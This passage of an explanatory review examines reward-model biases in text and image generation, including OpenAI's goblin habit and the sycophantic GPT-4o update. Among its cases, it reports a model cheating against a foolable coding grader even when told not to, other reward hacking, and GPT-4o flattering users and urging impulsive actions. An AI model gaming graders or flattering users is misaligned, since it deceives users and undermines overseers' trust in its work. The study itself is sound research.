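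The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model with the largest drop in the table, are especially hard to explain by a fixed preference for or against length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairs of answers from a broad collection of human preferences, making the worse answer longer and the better one shorter. The model then reversed 38.2% of the choices it had originally got right, the highest rate among the seven reward models tested. It appears to give extra words lower scores in worked mathematics and higher scores in more general requests.

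Reward models therefore do not always favour length, but some newer ones still do. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on chatbot arena votes where people had chosen the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. The models agreed with the voters between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time. The one that scored 22.9% belongs to the same recent Skywork series as three of the models in the table. However, Liu and colleagues deliberately selected votes that went against the usual pattern, so a reward model that had learned people's average taste would also do badly on them. The test shows that the failure occurs, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

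### Formatting, confidence and hedging

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark covers 12 biases, including several that have nothing to do with style, such as the order of the answers. For the style features, they rewrote the better answer to have less of the feature and the worse answer to have more. A stronger model then discarded rewrites that had changed which answer was really better. The benchmark reports the share of originally correct choices that became wrong. Results for three reward models of the same size show how the pattern varies:

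| Feature added to the worse answer | Older Skywork (v0.2) | Newer Skywork (V2) | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| Confident wording | 21.6% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Specific-sounding detail | 18.3% | 7.9% | 18.9% |
| Agreement with the user | 13.6% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
| Citations and authorities | 6.6% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

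Formatting did the most damage of any style feature in six of the seven reward models. The newer Skywork model, trained on a larger and more carefully filtered dataset, was less sensitive to most features but no less sensitive to agreement. Its measured sensitivity is probably too high, because some choices will flip after any rewrite. Across all the features Zhou and colleagues tested on it, 288 of its choices went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. For most of the other judges, clearly more choices went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

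Another benchmark, RM-Bench, combines length and formatting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and other Markdown formatting. In the hard part of the benchmark, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues' five reward models averaged 52.5% there, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

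Confidence is unusual among these habits because a response can score higher by leaving something out. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions where both answers were wrong, the four newer models scored the hedged one higher less than 6% of the time. Penalizing needless hesitation might be reasonable, but a user who gets a wrong answer needs the hedge. Optimizing for these scores could therefore remove useful content while rewards for other habits add padding.

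Some tests can't separate a bonus for confidence from a penalty for doubt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes wrong answers assertive and correct answers hesitant. Its formatting test adds equations and step headings to wrong solutions and leaves the correct ones plain. Zhou and colleagues also edit both answers in a pair, so their percentages measure the combined effect of adding a feature to one answer and removing it from the other.

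Sycophancy covers at least two behaviours, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested an agreeable tone, which their reward models favoured about as often as people did. Fein and colleagues tested agreement on facts by taking questions that a reward model could answer correctly and adding a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model could therefore match people's preferences on tone and still favour false answers.

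The evidence on smaller habits is thinner. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks (as in an opening "Sure!") as possible sources of bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Liu and colleagues include emoji among the features they try to correct.

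Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that a particular language model would be especially likely to write. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model they tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some language model. A test built around a list of known habits could miss this preference because it doesn't correspond to any single countable feature.

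## How did rewarded habits spread through ChatGPT?

A reward can also favour a habit that no tester would think to look for. In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often, usually as metaphors in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward meant for one optional personality. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so a reward given under one personality should not affect the others, but the goblins also appeared outside that personality.

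### From complaints to a reward audit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

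GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a bigger increase in creature words. A second analysis found that they were especially common in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt, text placed ahead of the user's messages, that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI had also encouraged this personality with a separate reward during reinforcement learning.

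OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model wrote during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

A reward with no bias for or against these words would have favoured them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but 21 is the smallest number that can produce 76.2%, with 16 favouring the words and five not. If there were 21 datasets and they were independent, chance would produce a result at least that strong about one time in 75. The bias is therefore probably real, but the percentage, like skew, doesn't measure its size.

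The audit also compared answers to the same task, but those answers could differ in more than the word "goblin". An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that word could have separated the two effects, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

### How concentrated were the goblins?

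The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly.

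The ratio alone doesn't prove that the reward was the cause. The Nerdy prompt includes instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, so even a model trained without the reward might have mentioned goblins more often under that prompt. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. A fairer test would give the same prompt and questions to two models, one trained with the reward and one without it.

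OpenAI's training records make the 78-fold ratio harder to interpret, and they are better evidence of spread than the ratio is. During training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the ratio between two rates stays the same when both grow by the same factor. In an invented example, if 4% of Nerdy samples and 0.05% of other samples mention a goblin at the start and both rates triple, they become 12% and 0.15%, and the ratio is still 80. So if the training samples resembled real conversations, this stretch of training made goblins more common everywhere but did not create the concentration under the Nerdy prompt, which would have come from the prompt itself or from earlier training.

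### How the word got out

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but every personality uses the same weights. Changing the weights to make one personality more playful can also change the others, and OpenAI concludes from the parallel rise that this happened.

OpenAI also describes a second route, through training data, as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
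2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in what the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of that writing as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model trained on those examples uses the word more readily.

The new model's outputs may then become examples, so the loop can repeat. After the fourth step, the loop can continue without the original reward.

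A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data therefore contained examples that could feed the loop, but the search didn't measure how much they contributed to the habit.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, based a controlled experiment on the goblin case. They trained two small models by imitation on answers that always included the word "Goblin", with a separate copy for each of 15 system prompts, and then tested each copy under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained with that prompt used the word in 60.1% of answers under the same prompt and in 50.5% under the others.

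In a related experiment, by contrast, a model trained under a "playful mentor" prompt used the word 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than elsewhere, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose that training changes behaviour everywhere when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. Across four behaviours, including the goblin habit, greater distance from that default correlated with narrower spread (0.72 on average in one model and 0.59 in the other).

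Earlier training also mattered. When a model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, the gap after a second round of goblin training under another prompt fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the first round had already taught the word generally. But the result suggests that the data route could be powerful if goblin-filled examples entered ChatGPT's general fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

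These experiments used imitation rather than reward. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could fool, always under a prompt describing a programmer. Cheating rose from zero to 49.8% of answers under that prompt and to 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. Cheating is very different from mentioning goblins, but the result supports OpenAI's claim that a rewarded behaviour can spread beyond the prompt used in training.

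### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. This would be expected even if the model hadn't changed, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions. Retiring it should cut the total by about that much, provided its former users then received responses similar to everyone else's.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI reports that it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4, so the habit evidently no longer depended on users choosing Nerdy. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 received the Nerdy reward during training, so the habit could have come from that reward, from the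 reused examples or from both.

Employees noticed the references to goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the wording, which bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice in a file that OpenAI had posted publicly, and the company gave its explanation later. The instruction discourages the word without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

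A goblin metaphor in a coding session is an addition, since the answer works without it. The habit may also have overridden a request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows a drawing GPT-5.5 made when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn made of text characters. It looks more like a goblin, but drawing with text characters is difficult, and one drawing isn't much evidence.

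*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, offers some outside evidence of the rise. It quotes Arena, a public chatbot-comparison site, as seeing growing use of creature words across successive GPT models, with no instruction against them on Arena's side. The post also describes small tests that mostly failed to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The post initially took such results as evidence against a reward explanation. But a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and ten samples are too few to detect a rare habit. A word that appears in 1% of answers will be missing from all ten about 90% of the time.

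OpenAI reports its findings as percentage changes and shares, without absolute rates, so it is unknown whether 1% is close to the true rate. It also doesn't explain how the Nerdy reward produced its scores, so it's unclear where the preference for creatures came from. Human raters may have enjoyed them, or an AI judge may have associated them with nerdiness. Most importantly, OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same. The company retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered the data, so even if the goblins disappear from later models, that won't show how much each change contributed. The evidence for where the habit grew is stronger than the evidence for how much the reward affected it.

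### The flattering update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This is a broader form of sycophancy than agreeing with a factual mistake.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that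 memory increased it broadly.

Changing only the weights on the rewards can change the sign of a trait's total bonus. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 for flattery and the feedback reward adds 0.5 (the numbers are invented). If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.14 points overall. If each has half the weight, it gains 0.10. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of flattery rise from about a quarter of the reference model's odds to nearly three times those odds. Such a reversal would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

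Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no cause for concern. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user data.

Employees gave a more critical account than OpenAI did. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that users preferred a version known internally as "HH" and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, user metrics outweighed staff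 doubts, but the accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch. According to The Decoder, the restored version from March also had sycophancy problems.

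### Comparing the two cases

OpenAI had changed the rewards for the default model, and the flattery reached users within days. The goblin reward applied to only one personality, and its effects built up over several releases. That also made the goblin habit harder to undo. In April 2025, OpenAI could return to an earlier GPT-4o that the reward change hadn't affected, but by the time it understood the goblin problem, the habit had entered the next model's training data.

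The evidence about cause is stronger for the goblins than for GPT-4o's flattery, even without a retraining run. OpenAI could count a word, compare rewarded outputs with and without it, and track its frequency through training. For GPT-4o, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparable figures. Restoring the old model confirmed that something in the update had increased the flattery, but this reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show whether the thumbs-up reward was responsible. In both cases, people reading conversations noticed the problem before any standard evaluation detected it.

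### Reports from other developers

The closest parallels come from research teams rather than other makers of large chatbots. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training a model to write small software tools and then use them. Early in training, tools whose code was split into several helper functions tended to earn high rewards because they passed more test questions. By the sixth training step, the model was writing elaborate helper functions even when the function named in a tool's description no longer matched any of them, which made the tool fail. The paper infers that the model had come to associate helper functions with reward. The order of events fits that explanation, but the pattern in one training run doesn't establish the cause.

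In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models began inserting stray non-English tokens into stories when their own verification signal supplied the reward. One story has a string of underscores and symbols where it should say how long or for whom a reporter had covered small-town oddities. The paper classes this as reward hacking. It is a clear case of unrequested content, but the single printed example does not show how often it happened.

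OpenAI isn't alone in finding a training fault only after it has affected more than one model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error, disclosed by Anthropic, that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought (the reasoning written before an answer) to the reward function. The same error had affected two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. It has no known link to added content.

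Many other changes in ChatGPT's habits come with no explanation. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…" and a May update that produced fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Rewards may well have encouraged both habits.

Sometimes the cause is something other than training. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate product changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model's weights had not changed, and that the symptoms varied so much because the changes affected different users at different times.

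## What does reward optimization do to the look of images?

Experiments on images isolate the effect of a reward better than OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and the flattery. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one image generator on different rewards and compared the pictures each copy produced.

Hong and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. Every copy started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts for about 3,000 steps, so differences between the copies should come mainly from their rewards. One copy trained on the Human Preference Score (HPS). Another was rewarded when an object detector, Grounding DINO, found the things the prompt named in its pictures. A third trained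 on ORM, a language model that accepts images and had already been fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. The last copy trained on HPS and the detector together.

The copy trained on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that the pictures looked unreal. The copies trained on the detector and prompt-match rewards produced simpler scenes built around the requested object. A prompt such as "a photo of a cow" doesn't specify colour or background, and each kind of reward gave the generator a different default for them. Combining the detector with HPS didn't remove the saturation. Hong and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and didn't measure saturation.

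They also tracked eight automatic scores during training. The HPS copy gained on HPS and on an aesthetic predictor but lost on the detector and prompt-match scores. The detector and prompt-match copies showed the reverse. PickScore, which like HPS predicts human preference, showed no consistent rise in any run. It should have risen if the HPS copy had simply become better at pleasing people.

On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, the results depended on the size of the generator:

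| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Prompt match | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Training on HPS raised the aesthetic rating of both models, but it raised realism only in the smaller one, which has about 1 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and images matched the prompt slightly less well. A weak generator can probably improve under almost any sensible reward, while a stronger one has more realism to lose. Training on the combined reward avoided the loss, so a preference reward doesn't have to make images less realistic.

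### Extra limbs and bent rackets

All the trained copies produced structural artifacts, whichever reward they were trained on. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalized such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same prompt, and people had marked one as clean and the other as flawed.

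HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53%. Random guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawed picture 0.290 and the clean one 0.227. The aesthetic predictor scored the clean picture higher 42% of the time. ImageReward did best among the established scorers, at 68% with ties counted as half.

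By contrast, the detector and the prompt-match reward each gave the clean picture and the one with artifacts the same score in about 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean picture usually scored higher (46 times out of 59 for the detector).

A reward that neither favours nor penalizes artifacts wouldn't by itself make them more common at the optimum, so if training increased them, there must be another cause. They may occur alongside something the reward does favour. Training can also damage a generator in ways that have little to do with the preference labels, according to *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, which describes an image generator made by the company Krea. In Krea's runs of DPO-style training, the model often widened the gap between preferred and rejected pictures by making both less likely, the rejected ones faster. It then drifted away from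 what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained artifacts appeared late in training.

Krea also found during reinforcement learning that rewarding only attractiveness and prompt-following could produce pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text, so it added a reward that penalizes structural errors. This supports Hong and colleagues' finding with a different generator, though Lee and colleagues give no figures.

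Hong and colleagues' evidence on artifacts is weaker than their evidence on colour. Their artifact detector showed no meaningful improvement in any run with the existing rewards, so those rewards failed to remove artifacts but may not have added any. Their main gallery compares the copies trained with those rewards to copies trained with an extra artifact penalty. It leaves out the original Janus-Pro, which may have drawn bent rackets too.

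### Asking for an ugly picture

A saturated picture of a cow may annoy a user who never mentioned colour, but it still fits the prompt. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that a polished picture would contradict. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, to include two to four qualities that preference datasets usually mark as bad, such as poor lighting or blur. One rewritten prompt was for a blurry, noisy and flat picture of a pizza.

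Each generator then made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the altered prompt, and Guo and colleagues scored both pictures against both prompts. The scores against the altered prompt test the reward model, which should give the picture made to be blurry the higher score when the prompt is for a blurry picture. The scores against the ordinary caption test the generator. If it followed the altered prompt, the second picture should look worse by conventional standards and score lower than the first.

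A larger language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, decided which picture really fitted the altered prompt better. These are the shares of pairs in which each scorer agreed:

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the picture that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, original version | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
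| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L only measure how well a picture and a text match. HPSv3, by contrast, usually gave a higher score to the picture that did not match the prompt. For one prompt asking for poor lighting and noise, it gave 11.56 to the ordinary picture and 0.17 to the picture with poor lighting and noise.

Each newer version of HPS did worse on this test. Guo and colleagues blame how its developers chose the data for HPSv3. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only comparisons with annotator confidence above 95%. Both rules make the labels more reliable, but they also discard disagreement, where unusual tastes are most likely to appear.

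The 38% and 97% figures may be unreliable because the model that supplied the correct answers also wrote the altered prompts, so any misunderstanding of a quality such as "flat" could affect both the prompts and the answers. People checked some of its judgments, and agreement was strong (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-5, used as an outside check, agreed 85% of the time, but that figure is probably too low because Guo and colleagues counted its ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

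Guo and colleagues removed pairs that Qwen labeled a tie, which is reasonable because those pairs have no right answer. But the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the altered picture was correct in roughly nine out of ten of the remaining pairs. A scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have done about as well as CLIP-L, so a high score doesn't prove that a scorer judges images closely against the prompt. HPSv3's result is harder to dismiss, since a scorer that ignored the requested style and chose at random would get about 50%. However, there is no exact before-and-after comparison for HPSv3. The paper lists CLIP or BLIP as the starting point for several of the other reward models, but not for this one.

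### Photographs, paintings and unhappy faces

Generated pictures might not be convincingly ugly, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs. They found 2,928 that a language model judged to be deliberately blurred, grainy, badly exposed or otherwise unconventional. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that specified the style, and on average it scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitate worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points. The pictures in each pair differ in more than style, because only one is a photograph, but a gap this large supports the original result.

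The results for paintings are striking but are weaker evidence than the photograph test. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and about 10,000 paintings an average of 5.86, below most of the modern generators on its leaderboard. But the paintings and the generated pictures had different prompts. Only score gaps within a prompt are meaningful, so a 5 for one prompt and a 12 for another may not be comparable. The photograph test avoids this problem by using the same prompt for both pictures.

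Guo and colleagues also edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, then compared the scores for each pair when the prompt called for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one 19% of the time, and the sad face higher 44% of the time. For BLIP, the figures were 96% and 95%.

### What the generators did

A biased reward model affects users only if developers train or steer a generator with it. Guo and colleagues therefore compared generators with versions of them that had received more preference training. The table gives the average HPSv3 score of each generator's pictures, all scored against the ordinary caption. HPSv3 favours polish so strongly that its score is a reasonable gauge of polish here.

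| Generator | Picture from ordinary caption | Picture from altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SD3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore version | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev further trained with DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score as rewards. Asking DanceFlux for flaws lowered its pictures' polish score by only about one point, and these altered pictures still scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary ones. In about 64% of cases, Qwen judged that DanceFlux's altered picture showed the requested qualities no better than its ordinary one. These cases, called overrides, include ties, so the 64% doesn't mean that the altered pictures usually showed those qualities less well.

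The effect also appeared with emotions. In BLIP scores for how clearly a face showed the requested feeling, DanceFlux got 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while Flux Dev got about 0.5 for both. The conference poster for the study, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), describes the same softening with prompts about war, pollution and censorship. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher than Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs the poster reports. That result is more informative about HPSv3 than about DanceFlux, which was trained on an earlier version of the same scorer.

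The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) only partly fits the pattern. It kept more polish than its base model when prompted for flaws, but Qwen's ratings showed no significant drop in how often the images moved towards the request (p = 0.57). BLIP's measure of fit with the altered prompt was almost unchanged, at 0.938 before optimization and 0.942 after, whereas it was 0.893 for Flux Dev and 0.813 for DanceFlux. Qwen's ratings counted even a small change in the right direction as a success, so the PickScore version may have complied as often as its base model but less fully.

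PickScore had also done much better than HPSv2.1 at recognizing pictures that fitted the altered prompts. Perhaps a generator loses the ability to make unattractive pictures mainly when its reward penalizes them, which would explain why the damage was worse in DanceFlux. The two pairs of generators also differ in base model and training method, so comparing them can't establish this. But the results don't support the claim that every preference reward makes a generator ignore requests for ugliness.

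### The case for a pretty default

Developers can defend aesthetic training because most people who request a picture of a pizza want an attractive one, and some qualities in the study, such as low clarity, look more like technical faults than artistic choices. Guo and colleagues also assembled their prompts from randomly chosen faults, and few users ask for several at once, so the failure rates don't measure how often real users are disappointed.

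Guo and colleagues reply that a lack of clarity is the only item on their list that could count as a fault, and that photographers use even blur deliberately. They also object to sacrificing users with unusual needs to please the majority. They argue that users who keep getting polished pictures from a generator learn to want what it makes, which they call reversed alignment. They don't measure this effect.

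The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general taste by default, provided it obeys explicit requests for something else. The practical defence supports attractive defaults but gives little reason to override a prompt, unless obeying unusual requests would make ordinary pictures worse. Results from Nano Banana, Google's generator, suggest that a model can obey such requests without that loss. Its ordinary pictures were about as polished as Flux Dev's, and its polish score fell by more than nine points when it was asked for flaws. Google hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't tell what training or prompt processing made this possible.

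### Krea's account of the "AI look"

Users were calling the polished default the "AI look" well before these experiments. The term usually means waxy skin, blurred backgrounds, bright light and simple compositions. Krea offered an explanation in July 2025, when it released FLUX.1 Krea, which Guo and colleagues call Flux Krea.

Part of the explanation is training data. Krea, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), reports that the LAION aesthetic predictor, which developers often use to select training images, is strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. A generator trained on images selected this way can learn to imitate this look.

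Krea's later technical report gives further reasons not to attribute the whole look to reward optimization. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in the pretraining data biased the model's output. They also describe excessive saturation and texture problems as common in versions that had not yet had supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training. Saturated colour can therefore appear without a preference reward, although Hong and colleagues' runs show that a reward can add to it.

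The other part of Krea's explanation is that training averages annotators' tastes. If some annotators love high-fashion photography and others love minimalist drawings, training on their pooled choices gives a model that satisfies neither group. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and flattened colour grading as typical results of mixed tastes.

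Krea reports this from experience, not from an experiment, but the Bradley–Terry model shows how it could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are as many fashion lovers as drawing lovers. Fashion lovers choose a glossy compromise over a fashion photograph 20% of the time, and drawing lovers choose it 90% of the time, so the compromise wins 55% of the time overall. If the percentages are reversed for a drawing, the compromise also beats the drawing 55% of the time, even though it is neither group's favourite. Its score is then higher than either favourite's by the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or 0.20. At β = 0.1, optimization would multiply the odds of producing the compromise rather than either favourite by about seven.

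Krea responded by training its model for one taste. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model*, the company thought that many open models were already too heavily fine-tuned to be useful starting points. Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, an earlier version of its Flux model. Krea fine-tuned it on hand-picked images and some synthetic ones, then used preference optimization with fewer than a million examples that followed its own artistic direction. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the result "opinionated" and advertises its lack of oversaturated textures.

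*The rise of opinionated models* includes an informal comparison of two images of a man. OpenAI's generator gave him shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background, while the blogger saw no trace of the AI look in Krea's version. The skin fits the complaint about the AI look, but the prompt had requested a blurred background by asking for "a soft bokeh effect".

Flux Krea gave the best results in the Flux family on Guo and colleagues' prompts, despite its preference training. When the prompt asked for flaws, its polish score fell by more than four points, versus about three for Flux Dev and one for DanceFlux. HPSv3 scored Krea's ordinary pictures almost the same as Flux Dev's, so the larger drop isn't because Krea's pictures were already rougher. Guo and colleagues suggest Krea kept its range because it came from an unaligned version and had only light preference training, or because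 that training followed a particular taste instead of a general one.

The comparison can't separate these explanations. Flux Dev had probably received aesthetic training before DanceGRPO began, so Flux Krea differs from DanceFlux in its starting point, data, training method and the taste it learned. Training flux-dev-raw on HPSv2.1 the same way as DanceFlux would show how much the starting point matters, but Guo and colleagues report no such run.

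Reward optimization can also narrow a model's images to a single style. Krea (2026) complains that most image models tend to return something "polished, safe, and nice", but it met a similar problem while building Krea 2. This generator uses a separate language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones before it produces an image. Lee and colleagues trained this expander with rewards for image quality and found that it could settle on one safe, high-scoring house style. They added a reward for variety within each group of pictures. When they reduced its weight too far, the variety quickly disappeared again, which is fairly direct evidence that the other rewards caused the narrowing.

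## How does reward optimization change the people in images?

The rewards that give pictures a house style also affect who appears in them. Mannering and colleagues studied one aspect, the attractiveness of the faces. They looked for a bias first in people who rank pictures, then in reward models and finally in generators.

### Do people rank attractive faces as better pictures?

The 47 participants in the user study each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed that AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

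The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, because neither could contain generator errors. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker under the fidelity wording (p = 0.028 for the difference). These p-values are good evidence of an effect, but they don't measure its size.

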